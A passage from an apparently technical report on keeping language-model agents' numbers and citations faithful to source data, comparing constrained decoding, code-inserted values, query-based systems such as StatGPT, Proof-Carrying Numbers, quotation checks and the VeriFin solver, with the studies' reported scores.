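The tests used two small open models and three sets of questions: ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 fields). Each cell below gives two F1 scores out of 100, first for citing the right documents and then for citing the right passages. An F1 score falls when a model cites wrong items or leaves out right ones.

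| Model and setting | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, baseline | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, constrained | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-hoc | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, baseline | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, constrained | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |
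| Gemma-3-12B, post-hoc | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |

The constraint improved the passage score in five of the six comparisons with the baseline. It also made models cite more often, raising the citation rate on BioASQ's yes/no questions from 35.6% to 90.4%. But most passage scores stayed below 31, so many citations were valid in form but pointed to the wrong text.

Post-hoc repair scored higher than the constraint on passages in every comparison, though once by only a tenth of a point. Repair can correct a quotation when the model gets one word wrong. Correcting numbers the same way would be dangerous, because the closest match to a wrong figure may be a different record's value.

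The constraint also did not reduce the model's tendency to cite the documents listed first. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, and the first two received 81.8% of citations in the baseline and 83.9% under the constraint. If citations were spread evenly, they would have received 40%. This result is expected, because all five identifiers were valid and the mask allowed any of them. An operator who lists candidate records for a model should shuffle them in testing to see whether the answers change.

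On ASQA, 56.6% of constrained answers ended in a fixed refusal after the retries ran out, compared with 0.2% in the baseline. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some documents lacked an explicit answer to quote. The retries may have made things worse, because each one raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, by 0.5 from an initial 0.7. Some passages were also too long and didn't match the reference passages. The paper's table lists these at 35.0% for constrained ASQA, but its text gives "35 examples".

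These refusals don't show that masking itself fails this often. In one of the paper's examples, the constrained setting would reject a passage at the first wrong word and start over, whereas a strict mask would have blocked that word and continued from there.

The software library citeformer forces models to cite from a given list. In one test, a prompt demanded citations to sources 7 and 8 when only six existed. The unconstrained model complied every time, and the constrained one never did. But citeformer's *Guarantees* describes another limit. If a search returns only irrelevant passages, the model still has to cite them, which is the same forced citation as in the 2023 example. A separate model-based check can flag such cases, but it can also make mistakes.

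By default, the library's strictest setting also cuts sentences off at 240 characters, because small models could otherwise stall before reaching a citation. The reference then comes directly after the cut. If a long sentence about R3 lost its final words, "among young people", a true statement about youth unemployment would become a false one about unemployment in general, with a valid reference attached. Operators can raise or remove the limit.

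According to citeformer's *ADR-013* (2026), most models return only a source number, so the library can't identify which passage the model relied on. Claude's own citations feature does return the passage, but it can't be used with structured outputs. Not knowing the passage matters less for a database like the five-record table, where each record holds a single value.

### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

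Models solve hard problems partly by writing out intermediate steps, and a strict format may leave little room for them. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found large drops in performance. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in free text and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. A format often improved results on tasks where the model picks from a list of categories. The order of the fields was part of the problem. On a word puzzle, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode gave the answer before the reasoning.

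Will Kurt of .txt, which develops software for constrained generation, disputed the result in *Say What You Mean*. He pointed out that the prompts weren't comparable. One told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or the fields to fill in. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with constrained generation than without it on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77% against 73% on the word puzzle.

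Kurt's employer has a stake in the answer, but Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran the tests independently and reached the same conclusion about Llama-3-8B. Castillo then tested GPT-4o-mini, which did about equally well in free text and with a schema on two tasks. On the third, tracking swapped objects, it scored 92.7% in free text and 65.9% with a schema.

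Later studies tried to separate the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave six open models the same prompts with and without masking. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer closed models scored almost as well when asked for a format, and sometimes better. With masking, though, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, dropped 59 points on maths in XML, where it wrote placeholders instead of solving the problems. It didn't have this problem in JSON, so JSON is the safer choice.

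Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick also cite results from 2025 that show both a benefit and a drawback of restricting output. Raspanti and colleagues found that masking can help models translate sentences into logic by preventing malformed formulas. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a restrictive output grammar limits which problems a model can solve if it leaves no room for reasoning.

Fan (2026) reports in *Capacity, Not Format* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on hard maths with and without JSON, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON. In *The Format Tax*, Haiku 4.5 did no worse on maths in JSON. The results probably differ because Fan's JSON format required many fields, and much of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit the length limit. Fan mostly requested JSON in the prompt without masking, so these figures are weak evidence about masks. The stronger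 Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on competition maths, but that is only seven problems out of 133.

One of Fan's results is more relevant to agents. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% when it answered in free text but 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool call, because it made the call without first working through the problem.

Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before the format applies. When Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had open models answer freely and then reformat the answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. The reformatting step roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose doing both in one pass, turning on the constraint when the model writes a trigger token. Anthropic already leaves Claude's thinking unconstrained and applies the grammar only to the final output.

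Choosing a record from a shortlist is similar to the classification tasks where format restrictions often helped, so masking only the references will probably do little harm. An agent that has to compare years or plan a calculation should first be allowed to reason without restrictions. No code has checked the numbers in that reasoning, so the operator should hide it from the user or mark it as unverified.

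## Having code insert the number instead of the model

A mask can guarantee that a reference names a real record, but the model still writes the number next to it and can write 6.4 where the record has 6.2. To prevent this, an operator can have the model write only a reference where the number should go. A renderer then fetches the value from the snapshot and prints it. The printed number always matches the cited record, though the model can still cite the wrong record or write a false sentence around the number.

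### From reference to printed number

For the question about Country A, the model might write this template, with its references in braces:

> Unemployment in Country A was {R2} in {R2.when}, up {difference(R2, R1)} from {R1.when}.

The renderer replaces each expression in braces. For {R2}, it looks up the record and prints its value and unit, 6.2%. For {difference(R2, R1)}, it checks that the two records are compatible and prints "0.5 percentage points". The user reads "Unemployment in Country A was 6.2% in 2025, up 0.5 percentage points from 2024."

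Numbers inserted by code don't need a match policy, because the model hasn't typed a figure to compare with a record. The operator only has to decide how to display them, for example to one decimal place.

| The model writes | What the code finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {R2} | A record in the snapshot | Prints 6.2% |
| {difference(R2, R1)} | A listed function and two compatible records | Prints 0.5 percentage points |
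| {R9} | No such record | Blocks the answer |
| {forecast(R2, R1)} | No such function | Blocks the answer |
| 6.4% | Digits outside braces | Blocks the answer |

A renderer acts only on what is in braces, so if the model types "6.4%" itself, the figure will reach the user unless a separate check catches it. The check has to run before the renderer fills in the template, because afterwards a typed 6.4 looks the same as an inserted one. Since every legitimate figure is inside braces, the check can reject any digit or number word outside them, apart from approved names such as "CO2". An operator who uses constrained decoding can block digits outside braces as the model writes.

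The model also wrote the word "up". If it had written "down", every reference would still resolve, and the user would read that unemployment fell by half a point. It's safer for the function to return the direction as well, so that code prints "up 0.5 percentage points" as a single phrase.

If the model cites R3 by mistake, the renderer prints 14.8%. It can also print the record's description beside the number, so a reader who sees "youth unemployment rate" might notice the mistake.

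### An early test with basketball games

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this design, which they called SymGen, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*. They gave each model data in labelled fields, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and asked for text with field names in place of values. A parser then filled in the values.

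The model can be prompted directly, to write the template straight away, or indirectly, to write ordinary text first and then rewrite it with references. The indirect method uses roughly twice as many tokens, and GPT-3.5 couldn't follow it reliably.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared the finished texts with reference texts to see whether templates make the writing worse. The table gives GPT-4's BLEU scores, which measure overlap in wording (higher means closer).

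| Task | Ordinary text | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of fictional people, no examples in the prompt | 30.08 | 33.31 | 35.02 |
| Same, with two examples | 32.43 | 36.83 | 37.56 |
| Basketball summaries, no examples | 4.94 | 2.24 | 4.66 |
| Same, with one example | 9.11 | 7.02 | 8.29 |

Templates got higher BLEU scores than ordinary text on biographies and somewhat lower scores on basketball, where the data are more complex. Small differences in BLEU mean little, because two good summaries of a game can share few phrases. Templates can hurt a weaker model much more than a stronger one. On 32 finance questions without examples, direct templates reduced GPT-3.5's acceptable answers from 30 to 21 and GPT-4's from 30 to 28.

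Some templates also failed to render. In the writing tests, up to 4% of texts had at least one reference that the parser couldn't resolve and replaced with "undefined". In up to 2%, the parser couldn't process the template at all. In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' tables, the share of texts with an unresolved reference rose in five of seven comparisons when examples were added to the prompt and fell in one, although they write that examples tended to reduce errors. An operator should therefore measure rendering errors after every change to the prompt, and treat an unresolved reference as a failed answer rather than print "undefined".

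How often the model chose the right field matters more for a citation rule. Three of the paper's authors checked the references in 20 basketball summaries by hand. They compared direct prompting with a simple program that searches finished text for each value in the data and links every match to that field.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the references | 99.77% | 99.52% |
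| Program searches for matching values | 35.40% | 46.10% |

The search does badly because many fields in a basketball game contain the same small numbers, just as 5.7 appears in both R1 and R4. The model selects a field when it writes the reference, but a program that has only the finished text can't reliably tell which of the matching fields is the right one. But the scores cover only the references that each method produced, so they don't show how many numbers the model typed without a reference.

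An error rate of 0.2% to 0.5% is low, but it comes from one kind of data and from models that are now old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with current models. These models would probably make fewer formatting mistakes, but a national statistics database has far more near-duplicates than one basketball game, so the operator should measure reference accuracy on the real database.

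Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether references help people check a text. They recruited 60 people online, and each judged four game summaries against the statistics, two with references and two without. In the summaries with references, hovering over a number showed which field it came from. The researchers planted an error in some summaries by swapping one reference for another with a slightly different value.

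People took 20% less time to check answers when they had the references, but they didn't find errors more often. They also felt 5% more confident in their judgements. Value insertion can't prevent swapped references, and operators shouldn't count on readers to catch them just because each number has a link. Faster checking still helps staff who review many answers.

### Calculations from a fixed list

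SymGen also let the model put arithmetic inside a reference for the parser to calculate. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 200 school maths problems and on 200 from a harder set, where a large random number replaced one of the numbers in each problem. On the original problems, GPT-4 scored 95% whether or not code did the arithmetic. On the harder set, it scored 64% when it did the arithmetic itself, 75% with SymGen and 79.5% when it wrote a whole program. Many of SymGen's errors came from sensible but incorrect attempts to express the problem in the template language.

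If a citation rule lets the model write any expression, the model can produce meaningless numbers. For example, R2 + R3 is valid arithmetic and gives 21%, but the sum of the general and youth unemployment rates is meaningless. Limiting the model to a fixed list of functions that check their inputs can prevent this.

Wilger, who helped build an AI assistant for a company's business data, describes such a design. The assistant occasionally gave a number that no tool had returned, because the model had done its own arithmetic and got it wrong. The team added a line to the prompt forbidding this, then a paragraph, then a list. The instructions grew to about two hundred words, and the team had an automated test to ensure nobody deleted them.

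The team then replaced the instructions with a type, a declaration in code of which fields a piece of data may have. The model can supply a number in only two ways:

- A citation names a tool call from the current turn and the field to read from its result.
- A computation names a formula from a fixed list and gives citations as its inputs.

Neither a citation nor a formula request has a field for a value, so the model has nowhere to put a number of its own. If a citation or formula doesn't resolve, the code blocks the answer and sends the model a plain-language error so it can try again. In the worked example, the model would cite the value of R2 and request the formula "difference" with R2 and R1 as inputs. Restricting citations to the current turn also stops the model from reusing a figure that it fetched earlier in the conversation and that may have changed since.

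Because the inputs must be citations, the model can't feed the result of one formula into another. A calculation with several steps therefore needs its own function. Suppose the user asks how many people were unemployed in Country A in 2025. A function for this would check that R2 is a rate, that R5 is its denominator, and that both are for the same country and year, then take 6.2% of 12.4 million.

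The result is 768,800, but the function should print "about 770,000" because both inputs are rounded and the true number could be anywhere from about 760,000 to 778,000. A function rounds sensibly every time, whereas a model doing this in prose might not.

A fixed list of functions limits which numbers the agent can report. If the list has no function for an average, the agent can't report one. The operator can log requests for missing functions and add the common ones, but someone has to write and test each addition.

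Wilger points out that a tool error can reach the answer as a 0, which the model may then present as good news. A tool that can't reach the database should therefore return an error, which blocks the answer, rather than a zero, which the renderer will print as a sourced value. Wilger gives no error rates from before or after the change, so the account explains the design well but doesn't show how much it helped.

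#### Keeping the reference between components

Many agents have several components, and references can get lost between them. In the systems Wilger describes, one component writes a brief for another in prose, the second calls the tools and replies in prose, and a third composes the answer. Between these steps, code may try to extract the numbers from the prose.

If the component that queries the five-record table reports "6.2% in 2025, up from 5.7%", the component that writes the answer receives two numbers and no record identifiers. It can copy the numbers, which brings back the original problem, or guess which records they came from, though 5.7 could be from R1 or R4. The querying component should instead pass on the references in a format that code can read, and only the renderer should turn them into figures. Wilger considers this the easiest fix on the list because the fault is in ordinary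 software, not in the model.

### StatGPT: writing a query instead of a reference

The model can choose from five records by looking at every identifier, but with millions it has to use a query that describes the right record. StatGPT, which the IMF developed with the software company EPAM, works this way. It uses SDMX, an international standard for describing and exchanging statistical data.

StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to the system's code, lists six steps for a data question. Applied to the worked example, they would be:

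1. Process the wording of the question.
2. Pick out the country and the period: Country A, 2025.
3. Search for matching indicators by meaning and by keyword, which might find both the unemployment rate and the youth unemployment rate.
4. Choose a dataset.
5. Check that the dataset has figures for that combination.
6. Run the query and format the result.

Tebrake and colleagues claim that this retrieves the exact published figures "every time". The claim is plausible for step 6, since a database returns what it contains, but it doesn't cover steps 2 to 4, where the system interprets the question. If step 3 chooses the youth unemployment rate by mistake, step 5 will confirm that the data exist and step 6 will return 14.8%, which is an exact published figure but the wrong answer. The same limit applies to the claim of "no hallucinations" in Tebrake's slides, which rests on the query running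 against a database.

The claim also can't cover everything the agent writes, because StatGPT has tools for searching publications and the web, and a figure from a web page doesn't come from a database query. An operator who wants the guarantee to apply to every number has to turn those tools off or mark their results as unverified.

StatGPT gives users ways to notice a wrong query. Global Trusted Data Commons' *GTDC Portal User Guide* describes a website that runs on StatGPT. The site shows the source and the processing steps, and users can change the country, indicator and period. If several datasets might fit, the agent asks the user to choose.

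The guide's example shows why choosing a dataset can be hard. A user asks for Japan's government debt in 2023, and the agent offers two datasets. One, from the *World Economic Outlook*, gives government debt in yen and as a share of GDP. The other covers portfolio investment in government debt securities. When the user picks the second, the agent asks in which countries Japan holds these investments and suggests the United States, Germany and China, so this dataset covers other governments' debt owned by Japanese investors. The agent recommends the *World Economic Outlook* to users who are unsure, which helps, but it still presents both datasets as relevant to the question.

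StatGPT can also answer only from the sources it can query. In late 2025, Research Live reported that StatGPT wasn't connected to the Office for National Statistics or the UK Data Service, although both offered SDMX access.

#### How often the query is right

An accuracy rate for StatGPT's queries doesn't seem to be public. EPAM (2024) reports that more than 100 people from statistical organisations evaluated version 2.0 on eight datasets and that their feedback was positive, but gives no error rate. The IMF's test of 25 prompts measured ChatGPT, not StatGPT.

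*SemPlan* (Teixeira, 2026) provides some evidence from a similar design. The test had 1,200 questions in English and Brazilian Portuguese about a fictional company's data. In one setting, the model wrote database queries in SQL. In another, it filled in a structured request with the measure, filters and period, and code turned this into a query, much as StatGPT does.

| Outcome | Model writes SQL | Model fills in a request |
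|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22.25% | 25.67% |
| Ended in an error | 31.0% | 60.6% |
| Wrongly refused | 21.42% | 1.58% |

The structured request was correct slightly more often, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But even 25.67% overstates how often users would have got a correct figure. It amounts to 308 questions, but the system answered only 194, so the score must include cases where the system was right not to answer. At most 16% of the questions can have led to a correct figure.

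The system was also very consistent. On 150 questions that Teixeira ran three times, the structured request gave the same verdict, right or wrong, in 98.67% of cases. A system can be consistent and still be wrong most of the time, so repeatability isn't a sign of accuracy.

A well-built system would probably do far better than these numbers. Teixeira used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, at low reasoning effort, and most of the failures were errors that better software might have repaired. The test also included ambiguous questions and deliberate attempts to break the rules. Still, it measured the part of the process that the phrase "every time" leaves out, and operators of query-based agents should measure it too, using real user questions.

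Asking users to clarify won't necessarily solve the problem. With the structured request, the decision about whether to ask was correct for 27.38% of 84 ambiguous questions. With a version Teixeira designed specifically to ask for clarification, it was correct for only 8.33%.

### Quotations that code copies

The same approach works for text. In April 2024, Matt Yeung described a method called deterministic quoting, which guarantees that the quotations in an answer are copied from the source unaltered by the model (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic's new Citations API*). A simple way to build this is to number the passages, have the model write the number of the one to quote, and have code print that passage.

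Anthropic offers something similar as a built-in feature of Claude. The operator supplies documents, and the software splits them into sentences. Claude writes its answer with citations in a compact internal format, and code converts each one into a location and the quoted text. The May 2026 version of the feature's documentation, *Citations*, guarantees that citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents.

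The guarantee covers the pointer and the quotation, but Claude still writes the sentence that the citation supports. In Willison's test, the quoted passage contains the figures 18 organisations and 70 models, and Claude's paraphrase repeats both correctly. No code would have stopped Claude from writing a wrong number.

An operator can have code print the number from the record the model cites, instead of the number the model typed. Anthropic lets operators supply their own blocks of text, which the software doesn't split further, so each record can be one block, such as "R2: unemployment rate, Country A, 2025, 6.2%". When Claude cites that block, code can look up R2 and print 6.2%. Splitting by sentence would be riskier, because it might separate a value from the words that say what it measures.

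Anthropic (2025) reports that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives in internal tests. It also quotes the head of Endex, which makes an agent for financial firms, as saying that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0%. One would expect this drop when code produces the pointers, but it doesn't show how often the cited passages supported the claims.

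The feature works poorly with JSON, which is a drawback for agents that pass data between components. It can't be used with structured outputs because citations have to appear between stretches of text, which a strict schema doesn't allow. An operator can ask for JSON in the prompt instead, but the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* warns that the answer may then have few or no citations.

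As a workaround, Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field, such as "unemployment_rate: 6.2%", and having code assemble the lines into structured data. The API doesn't guarantee that every field has a value or a citation, so the operator's code has to check for both. For a database of numbers, it's simpler to leave the citations feature off and use structured outputs with a field for the record and none for the value. The citations feature is more useful when the source is a long document and the reader needs to see the passage.

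## Checking the text after it is written

A validator reads the model's finished draft and checks the numbers before the user sees them. It works with any model and is fast. Gupta measured a median of about 9 microseconds for an answer with 14 claims. The validator catches very little if it only looks for a number anywhere in the database, and much more if it compares the number with the record the model cites, but that works only when the model cites one.

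### Searching for the value

The weakest check accepts a number if any record contains it. It would pass the false sentence "Unemployment in Country A was 5.7% in 2025", because R1 and R4 both contain 5.7.

This check gets worse as the database grows. If *n* records have values spread evenly over *k* possibilities, the chance that an invented value matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ.

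If there are 1,000 equally likely values, an invented number has a 39% chance of matching at least one of 500 records, and an 86% chance with 2,000 records. Real values cluster, though, and a model that invents an unemployment rate will usually invent a plausible one. Between 3.0% and 9.9% there are only 70 possible rates at one decimal place, so 100 records spread randomly over that range would match an invented rate 76% of the time.

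*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on research papers written by AI agents. The researchers searched the agents' result files for numbers from the papers, and human annotators judged whether each number had a proper source there. The annotators found no proper source for 53 of the 211 numbers, but the search accepted 50 of those 53. Most were real values in the wrong place, such as a standard deviation reported as a mean. When the researchers deliberately corrupted numbers by adding seven to the last digit, about 88% still matched something in the files.

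Their remedy adds two tests. A context score counts the words that a sentence shares with the label of the matching entry, and a decoy test accepts a number only if it scores higher than each of up to ten nearby false values. The context score raised the share of accepted numbers with a proper source from 77% to 92%. The decoy test cut the acceptance of deliberately wrong values from 18.9% to 1.3%. With both tests, the checker accepted 85 numbers, 78 of them correctly, but it also left out 80 that had a proper source. A number that fails such a check may therefore well be right.

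The method suits result files in which different experiments have different labels. It would do worse on a statistical database, where records share most of their words. The false sentence about 5.7%, for example, shares "unemployment", "country" and "A" with R1, and "unemployment", "country" and "2025" with R4. Both records score about 0.61 by the paper's formula, far above the threshold of 0.12. The decoys run from 4.7 to 6.7 in steps that miss 6.2, so none matches a record, and the checker would accept the false sentence. It's safer to have the model name the record it is citing.

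### Proof-Carrying Numbers

In the protocol that Solatorio proposes, every record returned by a tool has an identifier. The prompt tells the model to put each number it takes from the data inside a tag with that identifier. A verifier looks up the identifier among the retrieved records and compares the number with the record under the match policy. The number then gets one of three labels:

- **Verified:** the number has a tag and passes the comparison.
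- **Flagged:** the number has a tag but fails.
- **Bare:** the number has no tag.

Suppose a user asks for unemployment in Country A in 2025, and the policy is exact equality.

| The model writes | Tag | Label | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | R2 | Verified | Yes |
| 6.4% | R2 | Flagged | No |
| 6.2% | R9 | Flagged | Yes |
| 6.2% | None | Bare | Yes |
| 14.8% | R3 | Verified | No |

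The renderer works out the label and draws the mark, so the label stays the same even if the model writes "verified" or a tick after a number. The added text could still fool a reader. Solatorio's sample function edits only tagged numbers, so a tick typed after an untagged number would stay on the screen. The renderer should remove such symbols from the model's text, or use a mark that text can't imitate.

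#### What the theorems say

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. The proofs are short because they mostly restate how the verifier works, but the exact wording matters:

- **Soundness:** if the verifier labels a number Verified, there is a retrieved record that the number matches under the policy.
- **Completeness under honest tokens:** if the model tags a number with a retrieved record and the number matches that record, the verifier labels it Verified.
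- **Fail-closed:** the verifier treats a number as unverified if it has no valid tag, if its tag names a record that doesn't exist, or if it fails the policy.

The soundness theorem requires only that a matching record exist, not that it be the one identified in the tag, so a verifier that searched all the retrieved records for 5.7 would satisfy it. The sample code is stricter because it looks up the record by the tag's identifier. An operator who writes a new version should keep that lookup.

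Even the stricter version compares only the value and its unit, which is why 14.8% passes in the table above. "Verified" means only that a matching record exists, and the sentence may be about something else. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that growth in the Philippines "is projected to be 5.69%", and the protocol does not check the word "projected".

Completeness does not cover how often the model uses tags, so a correct 6.2% without a tag stays Bare. The fail-closed theorem covers only labels, so unverified numbers can remain on the screen, but it does rule out a mistake that other checkers make. VERITYGATE, for example, checks only what the model lists. It passed one claim for which the model had listed nothing, although all three human raters rejected the claim.

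Solatorio also shows that an operator can tighten the policy without causing any new number to be verified.

#### Use in Data360 Chat

Data360 Chat is a World Bank chatbot that answers questions about development indicators, such as GDP per capita in Kenya. The World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* describes Proof-Carrying Numbers as an optional part of the software. According to the World Bank's user guide, *Data analysis (Data360)*, a "Verified" badge means the user can trace the value to a tool result, and "Unverified" means the model gave the number without a matching result. The guide lists only these two states, so a number that contradicts its record may look the same as one the model never tagged.

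The guide warns that a badge isn't legal or audit approval. The software's home page is less careful and promises an end to guessing whether a statistic is "real". The guide also suggests asking the assistant which tool result a surprising number came from. The model writes that answer too, so it is safer to open the tool result itself.

The World Bank doesn't seem to have published the share of numbers in Data360 Chat that lack a tag, and Solatorio reports only "reasonable recall" from early experiments. The closest measurement is in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which asked models to add structured verification data to every answer. Claude did so about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. These figures count whole answers, and the verification data in an answer might not cover every number in it. If models tag numbers in Data360 Chat about as reliably,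 roughly one answer in ten would have no badges at all.

The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* says that the system never depends on the model behaving correctly, which is true in the sense that a number can't get a badge without passing the check. The share of correct numbers that get a badge does depend on the model, and users who see many correct numbers without one may stop paying attention to badges.

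### Checking quotations

An exact-substring check uses code to test whether the source contains the quoted words in the same order. It reliably catches altered quotations but doesn't test whether a quotation supports the claim.

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used such a check on facts about 410,000 species. A model extracted values such as temperature ranges from short descriptions and had to quote the text it took each value from. The check rejected 9.46% of 10.8 million candidates. In all 100 accepted records sampled, the quotation supported the value.

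When Wang checked the whole stored collection, only 90.12% of the quotations appeared word for word in the source, although the filter should have rejected the rest. Such differences can arise if the source changes after the check or if two programs compare text differently, so stored answers are worth checking again. Another 62,000 records had no quotation. In most programming languages, an empty string counts as part of every text, so code has to reject empty quotations separately.

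The descriptions themselves came from another language model. A quotation can therefore match its source perfectly and repeat something that model made up.

Exact matching can be too strict for text, just as it can for numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, also accepted quotations that differed slightly in formatting or had an ellipsis in the middle. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% of quotations passed with exact matching and 69.0% passed with the looser rules. However, a check that allows any ellipsis can accept a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. If a source says, "Unemployment fell in Country B and rose in Country A," the check would accept "Unemployment fell … in Country A".

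The study gave 14 models 222 medical questions and asked them to support every claim with a quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Full support was higher for GPT-5.4, at 75.6%. A language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and its judgments agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample.

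Most of the details missing from the quotations were in the text that Opus 5 had read. Zhang and colleagues searched that text and found full support for 85.1% of the model's claims. The model had often quoted too little, for example by leaving out the sentence about when a treatment should start. A substring check can't detect this, because an incomplete quotation can still match the source exactly.

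### Tracing a number to the code that produced it

A calculated number such as the 0.5-point rise has no record of its own, but it can be linked to the calculation. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) presents data-to-paper, a system that analyses a dataset and writes a research paper about it. A reader can click on a number in the results and follow links to a note, a table, the output file behind the table, and the lines of code that produced the file.

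The system tracks these links while it analyses the data and writes the tables and text, so it doesn't have to search for matching values afterwards. In the worked example, a reader who doubted the 0.5 could trace it to a line that subtracts R1 from R2. The links show where the number came from, but not whether the code used the right records.

### VeriFin: repeating the calculation

VeriFin does the calculation again and compares the results. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, designed it for questions about company accounts. US companies file their figures in XBRL, a format that labels each one for computers. For a question about Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year, the check works as follows:

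1. A language model reads the question and writes a plan, which states what to calculate, from which items, and for which period.
2. Code finds the items in the filed data. Here they are research and development, at $34,550 million, and selling, general and administrative costs, at $27,601 million.
3. Code looks for a formula that doesn't come from the answer under test. It can use the question, the filing's own account of how its items add up, a list of standard definitions, or the text of the filing.
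4. Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, compares the filed values and the formula with the answer.

The two items add up to $62,151 million, so VeriFin accepts that answer and rejects $62,200 million. It allows only for rounding, which here means half a million dollars either way. If it can't find an item or a formula, it abstains. Ordinary arithmetic could check this sum, but the solver can also report which conditions conflict.

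Hall and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 questions from the annual reports of 28 US companies. They removed the answers from the reports, so the models had to calculate them. The table shows how VeriFin handled three models' answers.

| Answering model | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 | 0 | 482 | 10 |
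| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 0 | 92 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

VeriFin accepted no wrong answers from these models or from three others, but a language model acting as judge accepted 87 from one of them, Qwen3-30B. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 92.2% of VeriFin's decisions were correct, and it abstained on 1.2% of questions.

VeriFin's drawback is that it also rejects correct answers. GPT-5.5 got 597 of the 600 questions right. VeriFin caught the model's three mistakes but also rejected 37 correct answers, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do. A bank might accept it for a published report, but an analyst who wants a quick estimate probably wouldn't.

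VeriFin abstained much more often on two other sets of questions, at rates of 18% to 51% on FinanceBench and 20% to 38% on TAT-DQA, depending on the model. The 600 questions are unusually easy for it to check because they come from the same filed relationships it uses to find formulas. The other two sets are probably a better guide to how often it would abstain in practice.

VeriFin still depends on a model's interpretation, because a model writes the plan. Some of the wrong rejections happened because the plan used the wrong year or mixed up net and gross property values. Misinterpretation could also make VeriFin accept a wrong answer. If the answering model and the planning model both used youth unemployment for a question about unemployment, the solver would find no discrepancy. Hall and colleagues saw no such case, but their 600 questions are about standard items in company accounts,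 which leaves less room for misunderstanding than most users' questions do.

### What retries do to the error rate

When a draft fails, the operator can have the model try again. Suppose that 20% of drafts are wrong, and that the validator passes 40% of wrong drafts and 95% of right ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 80 wrong ones and 760 right ones pass, so 9.5% of delivered answers are wrong. In general, if *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *a* the pass rate of wrong drafts and *b* the pass rate of right ones, the share of delivered answers that are wrong is

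*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

The other 160 drafts fail. The table shows what one retry does under different assumptions.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Delivered | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 840 | 80 | 9.5% |
| Independent retry | 974 | 93 | 9.5% |
| Feedback helps 80% of wrong drafts pass | 987 | 106 | 10.7% |
| Feedback cuts wrong drafts to 10% | 983 | 86 | 8.8% |
| Questions are harder, and half of new drafts are wrong | 948 | 112 | 11.8% |

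An independent retry has the same chances as the original attempt, so retrying gives users more right answers and more wrong ones at the same error rate. Retries are rarely independent, however, because the questions that fail tend to be the difficult ones.

Feedback can help the model correct its mistake, but it can also do harm if the model only switches to a reference that passes. A better validator would help more than any of these retries. If the validator passed only 10% of wrong drafts instead of 40%, the error rate without any retry would fall to 2.6%.

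*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tested two checks on an agent that writes database queries. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed in one set of tests were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in another. Both checks rely on the same definitions of what to measure, so an error in a definition can get past both.

Hall and colleagues tested feedback as a way to correct wrong answers that VeriFin had rejected. Simply asking Qwen3-30B to try again corrected 6.5% of its rejected wrong answers, while feedback from the solver corrected 46.3% on the first attempt. The comparison is rough because the two groups of answers differed. The test also left out right answers that VeriFin had rejected, which made up 37 of its 40 rejections for GPT-5.5. A model told that its right answer conflicts with the filing may replace it with a wrong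 one that passes.

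## Answers that satisfy the rule and are still wrong

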